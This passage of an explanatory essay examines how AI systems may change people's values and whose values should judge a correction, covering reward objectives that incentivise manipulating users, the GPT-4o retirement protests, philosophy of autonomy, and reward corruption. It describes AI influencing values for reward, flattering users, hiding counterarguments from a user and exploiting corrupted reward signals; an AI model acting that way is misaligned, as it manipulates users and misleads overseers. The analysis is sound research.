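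Authenticity doesn't clearly favour the earlier self. *Becoming more oneself?*, a study of people who received brain stimulation for obsessive-compulsive disorder, found that some changes felt alien to patients while others made them feel more like themselves. It warns against relying only on whether patients like the result, since coming closer to one's ideal self isn't the same as becoming more oneself. Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017), in *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie*, add that almost everyone has to rethink who they are at some point, for instance after a divorce or the death of a partner. Pugh, Maslen and Savulescu (2017), in *Deep Brain Stimulation, Authenticity and Value*, propose judging authenticity by a person's values over time rather than at a single moment, which gives earlier values some weight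 without making those held on any particular date decisive.

All of this was possible because the influence was reversible. The effects of stimulation can take up to a few hours to wear off, after which doctors can question the patient in a nearly uninfluenced state. If an AI's influence on values also faded when people stopped using it, researchers could interview users after a break. Otherwise, they would have to interview them before the system was switched on.

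### Optimising for initial values

Carrying out the earlier person's wishes can still go wrong even when everyone knows exactly what those wishes were. Carroll and colleagues examine an AI that follows the *initial-reward objective*, choosing the policy that maximises

E[ Σ_t R_{θ_0}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) ]

where θ_0 is the person's cognitive state at the start. The AI scores every later step by that first standard. It earns nothing extra by pleasing the changed person, so it would seem to have no reason to change anyone. On one interpretation, developers already do something like this when they learn a model of what people want and then train an AI against the frozen model. Carroll and colleagues find that the objective can fail in three ways.

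Letting people's earlier values decide can cause lock-in. Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI arrives. His initial standard favours conspiracy theories, so the AI keeps showing them to him. If he happens to stop believing them, the AI converts him again, even though he now hates this. Updating the AI's model of him from time to time may not help, because if he is locked in, he will ask for the same thing at each update.

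Lock-in can happen even when a person's initial values aren't bad. In a variant of the cooking game *Overcooked*, a player begins by enjoying only the delivery of finished soups, and each onion they put in a pot makes them enjoy onions more. A robot that tries to satisfy the player's initial preferences has a reason to keep them from ever handling onions, even when picking one up would raise the team's score. If it does, the player never finds out that they could have enjoyed both jobs.

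The same objective can also push people away from their initial values. Like the natural-shifts objective, it leads the AI to talk Derek, the would-be poet, into a life he will hate, and his ambition turns into an aversion.

Letting people's earlier values decide can also favor changes that make them miserable. In another of the paper's examples, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. The AI can make him anxious about dehydration until he aims for three, and he then drinks two. By his initial standard, his score rises from −1 to 0 because he now drinks the amount he originally wanted. By his new standard, it is −5 because he is anxious and still missing his target. Examples with the same structure can make the later person arbitrarily unhappy.

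Some of this comes from the formula rather than from relying on earlier values. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that people in their model can express preferences about influence only through how they score the AI's actions. If asked beforehand, a real Charlie would probably say that he wants to drink more water but doesn't want to be frightened into it. An advance directive could include that. Derek's case is harder because he may want to be a poet even knowing that it will make him unhappy. If so, the earlier Derek has already accepted the unhappiness, and only the later Derek objects.

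People repairing an influence years later aren't steering anyone's whole future, so they have less reason to keep players away from onions. But they can still cause lock-in. A court that applied the town's old values to everything would also reverse changes of mind that had nothing to do with the AI.

### Anchoring a population to its past

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, modelled what might happen if everyone had an assistant that held them near their past values. Each user's values are a point in a 60-dimensional space. Two other points represent the assistant's estimate of those values and the *environment*, which is the set of values that would serve the user best in current conditions. At every step, the assistant's estimate moves a fraction λ of the way towards the user's present values, so it is a moving average of the user's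 past values. The assistant pulls the user towards this estimate with strength α, while experience pulls the user towards the environment with strength w. Neighbours and chance also have some effect on the user's values.

For a single user, leaving out neighbours and chance, and an environment that changes at a steady speed v, the user ends up trailing it by a distance of

(v / w) · (1 + α/λ)

With the paper's default settings, α and λ are both 0.1, so the assistant doubles the lag. An assistant that learns faster does less damage. One that never updated its picture of the user's values, as strict loyalty to initial values would require, would do much more. By the same equations, with α at 0.1 and w at 0.05, the user would then move at only a third of the environment's speed and fall further behind indefinitely.

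Sudden change gave similar results. After an extreme shift in the environment, simulated users with a weak pull (α = 0.1) recovered quickly, but those with a strong pull (α = 0.5) remained badly adapted. They also kept using their assistants heavily, because in the model people trust an assistant that agrees with them, even when both are outdated.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that the environment is always right, meaning that the best values are by definition the ones people are moving towards. Anything that slows people down must then leave them worse off. Tomašev and colleagues concede that the model cannot distinguish adaptive change from harmful change, such as the erosion of human rights protections, and that anchoring might protect people against the harmful kind. They also assume that values change linearly and that all the assistants share the same settings. The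 model is good evidence that old values become a worse guide as circumstances change, but not that we should avoid consulting them when an AI caused the change, since a pull towards the past could then be what is needed to correct it.

A compromise would be to give earlier values some weight without letting them decide alone. Tomašev and colleagues mention the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who argues that a person whose values change should choose by a weighted combination of what their past, present and future selves value. However, someone would have to set the weights, and an AI that can influence people helps shape what their future selves value.

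### What a record can contain

Nobody can interview the town's earlier residents, so anyone who wants their verdict needs a record. It could include surveys, written principles such as a town charter, and archived text such as letters, newspapers and council minutes. A survey can represent the whole town, but only on the questions it asked, and a resident who ticked "the river matters to me" may never have said how many jobs it was worth. Written principles do rank some things above others, but usually in general terms. Archives show what people argued about without being asked, but they mostly cover the people who wrote things down.

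Ratings of AI answers are another possible source, with similar gaps. Tomašev and colleagues note that common training methods fix the standard when the data is collected. They cite Santurkar and colleagues (2023), who found that such training shifted models towards the opinions of liberal, richer and more educated groups.

Even when people carefully record their wishes for a situation they foresee, the record can be unclear. *First prosecution of a Dutch doctor since the Euthanasia Act of 2002* describes a woman who signed a euthanasia directive soon after being diagnosed with Alzheimer's disease. She had watched her mother and two brothers live with dementia in a nursing home. She discussed the directive with her family and two doctors, reconfirmed it over several years, and updated it in 2015. It asked for euthanasia "when I think the time is right". Once her dementia was severe, it was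 unclear whether anyone else could decide that the time had come. The doctor who ended her life was prosecuted, and was acquitted in 2019.

People would have to use the town's records to settle questions that nobody foresaw. Residents surveyed before the plant opened might have said that they wanted fish in the river, but not whether engineered fish that tolerate the waste would do, or whether an AI should run the river authority. Someone in the present would have to work out what those residents would have said, which means extrapolating from their recorded values. The system may have changed that person's own values.

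Earlier AI systems may also have shaped the earlier values. A previous recommender system could have made Bob a conspiracy theorist before the current AI arrived, and the initial-reward objective would then preserve that system's influence. Tomašev and colleagues cite a randomised experiment by Jakesch and colleagues (2023) in which writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's views on policy. Archived text written with such tools may therefore reflect some of the tools' influence as well as the writers' opinions. Using older records would avoid this, but a survey from 1990 would contain even less about the questions the town now faces, and many of its respondents would have died.

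## Letting the people affected decide by their present values

Anyone can ask the people beside the river what they value now, without consulting old records. These people would also bear the burden of any correction. If a court closes the chemical plant so that the fish can return, residents lose their jobs and their taxes fund the clean-up.

Overruling the residents looks like paternalism. They are competent adults who know what happened to the river and don't mind. The court would need a better reason to tell them they are wrong about what matters in their own town than that their values have changed. Parents, schools and employers also shaped what the earlier residents cared about, and nobody proposes to undo that.

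It is also unclear why people's earlier values should override their present ones. A woman of forty need not obey what she wanted at fifteen. And if residents from the year before the plant opened can overrule the present ones, residents from fifty years earlier, who perhaps thought rivers were for carrying away waste, could claim the right to overrule both. Using the values people held in the last year before the AI arrived excludes the AI's influence, but those values may still have been bad.

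### What people learn by changing

Values often improve with experience. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience *personally transformative* if it changes a person's values. A standard example is becoming a parent. People can't fully know what being a parent would be like for them until they have children, and by then they may care about different things. If living with an AI system is like this, the present residents know from experience what the earlier residents could only guess at.

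Governments face a similar problem with *nudges*, which steer people's choices without forbidding any option. A common test is whether a nudge makes people better off as judged by themselves. Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, argues that this test works when people already know what they want and the nudge helps them get it, or when they lack the self-control to act on what they want. The result is ambiguous when the nudge itself produces the preferences by which people later judge it.

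Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, give two reasons for deferring to the people who make a choice: it respects their judgment, and they may be uniquely placed to know whether the choice made them better off. But after a transformative experience, people might be happy whatever they had chosen. The residents may be content with their jobs and a dead river, but they might have been just as content with a living river and no plant, so their contentment doesn't favour either outcome. Paul and Sunstein think a direct comparison of welfare might settle such cases, though they acknowledge serious doubts about whether such different lives can be compared.

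Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, looks for a test to replace people's approval of a nudge, because they may approve only as a result of the values the nudge gave them. He draws on his weighted average of the values of a person's past, present and future selves, in which no self has a veto simply because of when it exists.

An AI can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and whether that scores better than leaving him alone depends on how his natural and converted selves are weighted. If the AI leaves him alone, only natural Bob ever exists, and he scores each step at 10. If it converts him, natural Bob scores each step at −100 and converted Bob scores it at 100. If natural Bob's weight is w and converted Bob's is 1 − w, the average is 100 − 200w, which is above 10 when w is below 0.45. With fixed weights, natural Bob can therefore block the conversion if he has at least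 45% of the weight, however long it would last. But each self's weight could instead be proportional to how long it exists. Natural Bob exists only for the first step, so he would have half the weight after two steps and a third after three, at which point conversion wins. The AI could then give converted Bob's scores more weight by making him last longer.

### Optimising for present approval

An AI could also follow people's values as they change. Carroll and colleagues describe two ways to do this. The *real-time-reward objective* tells the AI to maximise

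E[ Σ_t R_{θ_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) ]

where θ_t is the person's cognitive state at step t. It scores each moment by the standard the person holds at that moment, on the grounds that this is the self who lives through it. The *final-reward objective* is

E[ Σ_t R_{θ_H}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) ]

where θ_H is the cognitive state the person ends up in after H steps. It relies on hindsight, because people tend to refine their judgments over time. Carroll and colleagues compare it to training chatbots on human ratings, since raters judge an answer after reading it. By then, the answer may have flattered them or hidden something from them.

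Under the real-time objective, converting Bob is worthwhile from the third step, once his later approval outweighs his initial −100. The final-reward objective leaves out the initial −100, because converted Bob also scores the step that converted him. A single exposure therefore yields 100, compared with 10 for doing nothing.

With the same numbers, the real-time objective justifies converting Bob after three steps but would not justify changing him back over any number of steps. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist and the AI stops the conspiracy theories, converted Bob would score the first step without them at −100, and natural Bob would score each later step at 10. Continuing them would score 100 at every step.

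Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result about the real-time objective, using a finite, deterministic model in which a person has two possible sets of values. The person starts with the original values and acquires the new ones only if the AI takes a particular action in a situation it can reach. The change is permanent. Suppose also that, over an endless future, the AI can earn a higher average reward per step after the change than it ever could without it. Then, if the AI plans far enough ahead, every optimal policy influences the person, because any reward lost in making the change is eventually outweighed by a gain that lasts for the rest of the planning period. The theorem doesn't cover Bob, who returns to his natural state when the AI does nothing, but a similar calculation applies to him.

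The theorem requires only that the changed person gives higher scores, which could be true of someone who has learned to love music or someone who has become easier to please. Planning less far ahead isn't a reliable remedy either, because a recommender that looks only one step ahead will choose clickbait, which gets a click now but makes users trust its recommendations less later.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

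In August 2025, OpenAI had to decide how much weight to give the present wishes of people attached to GPT-4o. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that the model, released in May 2024, was ChatGPT's default for 451 days. OpenAI had already reversed an update in April 2025 because it made GPT-4o's answers too flattering. On 7 August, the company made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users.

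Protests began within hours, many under the hashtag #Keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) cites a student who told OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Within days the company brought GPT-4o back, but only for paying subscribers (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026). The restoration was also partial because the system could switch models during a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen, as the head of ChatGPT confirmed in September.

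On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that subscribers had wanted more time to adapt and had preferred the model's warmth, and that newer models had improved personalities and more customisation options. It also said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure probably understates demand, because people without a subscription could not choose it. Business, enterprise and education customers kept GPT-4o inside custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

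Developers can still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface, though Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) reports that this access will end in January 2027. The campaign has continued since the retirement, and *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, reports that a supporter asked OpenAI in October 2026 to release the model's weights, the learned numbers that would let others run it.

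### What the protesters wrote

Attachment was a common theme, but estimates of how common vary widely. *The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) classified 150 posts from the first 48 hours and found that 78% of the 74 Japanese posts and 38% of the 76 English ones expressed attachment. Lai examined 1,482 English posts from 381 accounts over nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks, and 6% did both.

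Wu's sample is much larger, with 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the posts, 22,879 included a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing the changes to it. A post could count toward two reasons, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Reason | Share of posts giving a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust and continuity of the relationship | 36.7% |
| Style and quality of its replies | 30.6% |
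| Users' rights | 29.2% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28.2% |
| Public value and social ethics | 25.2% |
| Personalised support and shared history | 11.4% |

Many protesters objected to paternalism as such. One user Lai quotes compared OpenAI to "a tyrant parent yanking the plate away". Posts that mentioned a loss of choice used the language of rights 28% of the time, compared with 15% for other posts. Among the 31 posts with the most coercive wording, such as "forced" or "imposed", the figure was 52%. Language of grief and betrayal showed no clear increase. Lai's data are correlational and the group of 31 posts is small, but they suggest that some users were defending both the model and their authority to choose. Among posts in Wu's sample that made a demand, 46% asked OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, and 42% asked for access to GPT-4o.

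These samples come mostly from people who cared enough to post publicly, and a few of them posted a lot. Wu's accounts averaged nearly ten posts each. Wu also classified the posts with GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the disputed model, and has so far reported only preliminary checks of its reliability. A broader dataset gives some support to the claim that discontent was widespread. In *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026) collected 668,063 Reddit posts about AI systems from several companies. Around GPT-5's release, the share of negative posts in discussions of OpenAI rose by 10.3 percentage points. The release of GPT-5.1 partly reversed this trend.

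### A real loss, or a product that defended itself

One explanation is that users had found something good and objected to losing it. Many described specific work that GPT-4o did better, and OpenAI used their complaints to improve its next models. On this view, the protest shows why present users are worth consulting, since they know from daily use what a model is like.

The other explanation is that GPT-4o had shaped users' resistance to its removal. It was known for a people-pleasing style, and *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) found that posts about emotional engagement with ChatGPT began to rise in May 2024, shortly after GPT-4o's release. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) compares the switch to GPT-5 with an update to the companion app Replika. In both cases, users who wrote about the chatbot as someone they were attached to more often showed signs of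 poor mental health and longed for the old version. People's wish to keep a product is weaker evidence that it is good for them if the product itself produced that wish.

But an attachment isn't a mistake just because an AI caused it. Friends also cause people to miss them. Users can also be aware of their dependence. One person interviewed for *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026) called their emotional dependence on ChatGPT the biggest concern, said "I am not blind", and still mourned GPT-4o's warmth. Both explanations can be true, even of the same person.

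GPT-4o may not have been unusual. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*, reports that in November 2026 users were also mourning GPT-5.6 and calling its replacement inferior. People may dislike losing any tool they have learned to use well, or each of these models may make its users fond of it.

Measuring what changed between models is one way to test the claim that users lost something real. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, ran GPT-4o and two later models through 14 scripted emotional conversations, five times each, and had a language model score the 2,100 replies. Average empathy scores were nearly identical, between 8.73 and 8.83 out of 10. GPT-4o scored lower than GPT-5-mini at detecting a crisis (8.41 against 9.20) but higher at avoiding harmful or overreaching advice (9.70 against 9.28). Users who said newer models had lost empathy may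 therefore have been wrong about what they missed. However, GPT-5-mini was a smaller model than GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o in August, and a scoring guide for empathy may not measure humour, familiarity or a shared history.

A randomised experiment would be more informative. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group became about 0.10 standard deviations less lonely than the one-day group. Two weeks after the experiment, when participants could use AI again, the difference was 0.16. The two-week group also said they were using AI less than the one-day group, although usage logs showed no significant difference. The experiment doesn't settle the dispute over GPT-4o, because participants gave up every assistant rather than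 one model and mostly used AI for practical tasks. It also excluded anyone who wouldn't stop using AI for $40 a week, probably including some of the most attached users.

OpenAI could have tested these explanations by recording what new users valued, assigning them at random to GPT-4o or a less flattering model for some months, and then moving everyone to the same replacement. If GPT-4o provided a real good, its former users should have fared worse in their work or relationships after the switch. They should also have preferred its answers without knowing which model wrote them, and still wanted it back once the habit had faded. If it had mainly produced an attachment to itself, they should have done as well or better without it, and their wish for its return should have faded. Some users might have been less lonely without GPT-4o and still wanted it back. The experiment would not show whether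 OpenAI would have been right to overrule them, because people care about more than loneliness.

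## Reversing only the changes that came about illegitimately

A court could look at how the river town's residents came to change their values, instead of choosing between their earlier and present ones. Some residents may have stopped caring about the river after reading accurate reports about the jobs and the clinic that the chemical plant paid for. Others may have stopped because their AI assistants ridiculed them whenever they mentioned dead fish. The court could try to undo only the changes caused by the ridicule.

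A *legitimate value change* is one that came about in a way that gives no reason to reverse it. Undoing only illegitimate changes may restore neither the old values nor the ones people would have had without the AI. For example, the resident's support for the plant rose from 4 to 8, but would have reached only 5 without the AI. If accurate reports account for 2 of the 3 points the AI added and ridicule for 1, a correction should remove only the point due to ridicule, which brings the resident back to 7.

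### Three ways to end up loving jazz

Nora Ammann develops this view in *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, a series of online essays, and in a workshop paper, *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*. Ammann argues that human values are malleable, that some changes in them are legitimate and others aren't, and that AI systems are increasingly able to affect how these values change. Ammann concludes that designers should make sure AI systems neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones.

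Ammann disputes the objection that only people's views about means change, while their deepest values stay fixed. On that view, someone who comes to love poetry may just have found another way of getting pleasure. Ammann replies that we can always invent a deeper value to explain away a change, so doing this explains nothing. People also run into situations they had never imagined, and they can't already have a settled attitude to those.

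Ammann separates legitimate from illegitimate value changes by comparing people who all end up loving jazz. Daniel finds it boring but suspects that he is missing something, so he listens attentively for weeks until he enjoys it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses coercive persuasion and drugs to make its members love it. Both now value the same thing, so the problem with Elsa's case must be how she came to value it. For Ammann, the difference is how far each of them determined the process and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it.

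A recommender system shows Finley one video about jazz after another, and within weeks Finley is going to concerts and reading books about it. Nobody forced Finley to watch, but Finley wasn't looking for jazz either, and such systems can exploit compulsive habits. Ammann thinks this change is neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate.

An AI can also prevent legitimate changes. Ammann draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of *value collapse*, in which people express what they care about as a metric, pay attention to what the metric captures, and gradually stop noticing the rest. An assistant that suggests hobbies by matching them to a fixed list of someone's values could keep that person from discovering new values.

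Ammann offers self-determination only as a starting point, and names parenting and education as cases that still need work. Children don't choose most of what shapes them, yet few people would call every childhood illegitimate. The criterion also doesn't depend on whether the new values are good. Ammann accepts that it would normally forbid pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful, and thinks that giving up legitimacy would risk much worse outcomes. But if someone had already pressed the button, few of us would want to bring the wars back. So an illegitimate origin seems to be a reason to reverse a change, but one that other reasons can outweigh.

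### Resistance, brainwashing and sour grapes

Philosophers who study autonomy have worked on a similar problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* describes autonomous people as governing themselves by considerations and desires that aren't simply imposed from outside. A person's present desires may not reveal whether they were imposed, so some philosophers look at where the desires came from.

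John Christman proposed a test of this kind in 1991, which Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes in full. A person is autonomous with respect to a desire if

- they did not resist its development while paying attention to it, or would not have resisted had they paid attention;
- their lack of resistance did not come from something that inhibits self-reflection;
- their self-reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

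Elsa fails this test if the cult's drugs stopped her from reflecting. Daniel passes, since he was paying attention and wanted the change.

Christman (1993) admits in *Defending Historical Autonomy*, a reply to Mele, that some problems remain. Irrelevant accidents could affect what someone would have done in a hypothetical situation. People's attitude to a trait can also differ from their attitude to how they got it. For example, a pianist might love being able to play but hate their former teacher's methods.

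Christman later changed the test. In the 2009 version, discussed in *Autonomous by default* (Quante, 2012), a value counts as a person's own if they would not feel *alienated* from it after reflecting critically on it and its history, under a variety of conditions and with nothing distorting the reflection. This means that they could still fit the value into an acceptable story of their life. Quante objects that it is unclear how much alienation is too much. If any discomfort counts, hardly anyone is autonomous, but if only a deep rupture counts, the test accepts too many values as the person's own.

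The best-known argument that present approval isn't enough comes from Mele's book *Autonomous Agents* (1995). Ann is an extremely productive philosopher who came to value her work above almost everything else. Beth is just as talented but has other interests and publishes less. Their dean wants Beth to produce more, so he hires brainwashers to give her Ann's values without her knowledge. Beth now works as hard as Ann and, on reflection, fully endorses her new priorities. Mele thinks Ann is autonomous and Beth isn't, although neither woman's present state of mind would show the difference.

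On this account, the problem is that the brainwashers bypassed Beth's ability to assess her values and decide whether to keep them. De Marco (2021) points out in *Nonconsensual neurocorrectives, bypassing, and free action* that ordinary influences bypass this ability all the time. A spike in blood sugar, for example, can affect a decision, but nobody thinks it destroys the person's freedom. Defenders of such views therefore add conditions, such as that the change is substantial or that the person had no fair opportunity to evaluate it. Some also ask whether the new values are *unsheddable*, which for Mele means roughly that the person can't get rid of them or weaken them much over the period in question.

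Not everyone thinks that history matters. In *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame*, Talbert (2009) discusses Beth, another of Mele's characters, whom manipulators turn into a psychological duplicate of the murderer Charles Manson. If she then maliciously injures someone, Talbert thinks we can reasonably blame her, because what she did expresses ill will, wherever the ill will came from. This is a claim about blame, and we could accept it while still thinking that someone should try to restore her old values, and that she is a poor judge of the people who took them away.

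Values can also change without any persuasion. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster discusses *adaptive preferences*, which people form by unconsciously adjusting their wants to what they can get. The title refers to the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster contrasts this with deliberately training oneself to want what is available. He also suggests that adaptation can be told apart from learning because an adaptive preference tends to reverse when the options change back. If the river's residents stopped caring because they thought it was past saving, a credible plan to clean it should revive their concern. An AI could cause this kind of change just by polluting the river.

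### Leaving a religion

Suppose Leah grew up in a strict church and is a firm believer. One evening she asks an AI assistant about two passages of scripture that seem to contradict, and for the next seven months she discusses religion with it most nights. Everything it tells her is true, and its arguments are good. But it chooses which arguments to give her and leaves out the best replies from her own tradition. Leah doesn't know this. She leaves the church and says she is happier.

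| Test | Question about Leah | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Self-determination (Ammann) | Could she steer or stop the process? | Partly. She began it and could have quit, but she couldn't correct for a selection she didn't know about. |
| Resistance (Christman's 1991 test) | Would she have resisted if she had noticed the selection? | It depends on when she would have noticed. |
| Alienation (Christman's 2009 test) | Would she disown her new outlook after reflecting on its history? | Probably not. |
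| Bypassing (De Marco) | Did the change go around her ability to assess reasons? | Apparently not. She assessed every argument she heard. |
| Adaptation (Elster) | Did she adjust her wants to what she could get? | Probably not when she left, but perhaps when she believed. |

The two versions of Christman's test can give different results for Leah. In the first month, she would probably have ended the conversations if she had learned that the assistant was leaving out her church's replies. By the sixth month, she might not have cared. The 1991 test doesn't specify which of these reactions counts. Under the 2009 test, she could be angry about the omissions and still keep her new outlook, like the pianist who hated the teacher.

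It is also debatable whether the assistant bypassed Leah's judgment. She couldn't assess replies she never saw, so one could call hidden selection a form of bypassing. But the preachers of her childhood presumably didn't give her the best case for atheism either. If one-sided selection makes a change illegitimate, her faith may be as suspect as its loss. And if leaving the church would have meant losing her family, she may have wanted to stay partly because she had no acceptable alternative. Restoring her faith would then restore what Elster calls an adaptive preference.

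Some philosophers would stop looking for a flaw in the process. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Manipulation and Moral Responsibility* (2019) describes a "hard-line" reply to stories about manipulation, on which manipulated people are as responsible for what they do as anyone else, since ordinary people also go through radical transformations such as religious conversion. Sripada's *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?* reports that many philosophers believe manipulation makes people unfree by damaging their psychological capacities. If they are right, Leah may have little to complain about, since seven months of argument could even have made her better at reasoning.

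The assistant's reasons for choosing its arguments might matter too. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) criticises systems that keep people engaged by exploiting their momentary desires, and that change their views as a by-product. Leah might mind if the assistant chose arguments against her faith because they kept her talking, but not if it chose them because it rated them strongest. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) quotes a definition of manipulation on which people feel "played" when they learn that someone has manipulated them. Leah could feel played or not by the same transcript, depending on what she learned about the assistant's aims.

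Researchers who look for such effects in real conversations have to settle these questions in advance. Sharma and colleagues, for example, told the language model that classified their transcripts not to count a change as value distortion if it followed naturally from correcting a factual misunderstanding. The change Leah's assistant caused might not count as distortion under that rule, because everything it said was true.

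### Whose sense of what is objectionable

Christman's test relies on what the person would object to, which an AI can also change. Seven months with the assistant may have led Leah to see one-sided argument as normal. If we ask her now whether the process was acceptable, her answer will depend on standards the system helped to shape, just as it would if we asked about the results.

De Marco calls the extreme version of this a hard case. Paul is a selfish father, and while he sleeps, scientists replace his values with those of a devoted one. The next morning he is surprised by how much he cares about his daughter. He thinks it over, embraces the change and takes out a loan to pay for her college. He had an opportunity to reflect, but he judged the change entirely by the implanted values. De Marco concludes that nobody who holds a bypassing view has fully explained how someone like Paul could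 come to act freely on his new values.

Asking the earlier person is no easier. The devout Leah may have thought it wrong to listen to unbelievers, in which case nothing could have led her out of the church legitimately. An outsider isn't neutral either. Quante notes that Christman allows an onlooker to do the hypothetical reflecting on someone's behalf. A secular onlooker might say that the church's demand for obedience had inhibited Leah's reflection, while a church elder might blame her pride. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that if an account of autonomy excludes people because of their religious faith, it denies them an authentic voice on whether such faith is valid, and so prejudges the debate. The same presumably applies to an account that excludes people because they lost their faith.

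Defenders can reply that few changes are as complete as Paul's. De Marco contrasts him with Judith, in whom manipulators have implanted only a strong desire to punch her friend. Her other values are intact, and she can use them to disown that desire. Even Paul may have kept a value he can use to judge his new ones. In a story that De Marco adapts from Mele, Paul always valued his own happiness most, and the scientists left that value unchanged. Over the following year he finds that his children make him happier than anything else, so he now has a reason of his own for keeping his new values. Leah's church may have taught her to hate being misled, and she may still hate it. If so, she can condemn the hidden selection by a standard that she held both before and after it. This is a good reply when an AI has changed only some of a person's values, but it gets weaker the more of them the AI has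 changed.

People who disagree about religion may also agree about methods. In the English case *Allcard v Skinner* (1887), a woman had joined a religious sisterhood, given it her property and later left. The sisterhood's rules forbade her to seek outside advice without permission. The Court of Appeal presumed that she had made the gifts under undue influence, without having to decide whether her faith was sound. She still lost, because she had waited about six years after leaving before suing. The case concerned property, though, which is easier to restore than a person's earlier faith.

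To limit how often anyone has to judge, Quante suggests treating people as autonomous unless someone raises a specific challenge. Leah would not have to prove that her unbelief was her own, and anyone who doubted it would have to point to evidence, such as a log showing what the assistant left out. This seems right for most changes of mind, but it leaves in place any illegitimate change that nobody can document.

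### When the causes cannot be separated

The resident who should return to 7 was an easy case, because the accurate reports and the ridicule each added their own points. Leah's case may not divide up like that. Suppose she starts by giving odds of 8 to 1 that her religion is true. Six good arguments against it would each halve the odds, and six good replies would each double them.

| What Leah hears | Her odds that the religion is true |
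|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 to 1 |
| All twelve arguments | 8 to 1 |
| Only the six against | 1 to 8 |

Leah lost her faith after hearing six true arguments, while the assistant withheld six replies. Compared with hearing nothing, the arguments explain the whole change, which sounds legitimate, but compared with hearing everything, the withheld replies explain all of it, which doesn't. Both explanations are accurate, so choosing between them means choosing a baseline, which looking at the process was supposed to avoid.

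Nobody could hear every argument about religion, so any assistant has to leave some out. We can't call its selection unfair without a view about which arguments it should have included. If the assistant also summarised Leah's news and recommended her books, it partly chose the sources she might have used to check it.

Developers who train AI systems on people's judgments face this problem in practice. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) recommends different treatments for different kinds of change. Developers could reweight the data if a person's moral preferences have changed legitimately, or use methods that tolerate noise if the person's answers vary at random. But either choice requires knowing what caused the change.

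One reply is that legitimacy can come in degrees. Ammann allows for this, and De Marco thinks people may be more or less free in what they do. That fits Leah's case well, but if we called her change 60% legitimate, we still wouldn't know what to do about it.

A better reply is to repair the process and accept the result. Someone could show Leah the six missing replies and explain that the assistant had left them out. Defenders could then treat her conclusion as legitimate whether she returned to her church or considered the replies and stayed away. Nobody would need to work out how much of the original change was the assistant's fault. The repair would also respect Leah's judgment, whereas having brainwashers restore Beth's old values while she slept would bypass Beth's judgment a second time.

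Such a repair may be more practical with an AI than with a cult or a parent, because the company that runs the assistant may have kept a record of every conversation. It would still be incomplete, since Leah may have lost her friends in the church, and the replies may no longer move her as they once would have. Someone also has to decide which replies were missing. A theologian who has never used the assistant could do this for Leah, but in the river town it may be hard to find anyone whose information about the river didn't come through the AI.

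## Finding a judge the AI has not influenced

The river town could ask people in a place where nobody uses the AI whether its dead river is a loss. An outside judge would not have to reconstruct what the residents used to value or trace how each of them changed. But the judge would have to be independent of the AI's influence, competent to assess its effects, and entitled to decide for other people.

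Independence is the easiest of these to study formally, because engineers face a similar problem when a machine learns from a faulty signal. They have worked out when reports from other sources can correct the fault.

### Learning from rewards that may be wrong

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents whose rewards may be misleading. In one example, an agent playing a boat-racing game scored highly by circling a small lagoon and hitting the same targets, while losing every race. In another, a household robot gets the maximum score whenever it stands in the shower, because the water shorts out its reward sensor.

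Their model is an MDP in which each state s has a true reward Ṙ(s) between 0 and 1. A *corruption function* C_s turns this into the reward that the agent observes:

R̂(s) = C_s(Ṙ(s))

In the shower, C_s outputs 1 whatever the true reward is. Everitt and colleagues measure failure by *regret*, which is how much less true reward an agent collects than an agent that knew the true rewards from the start.

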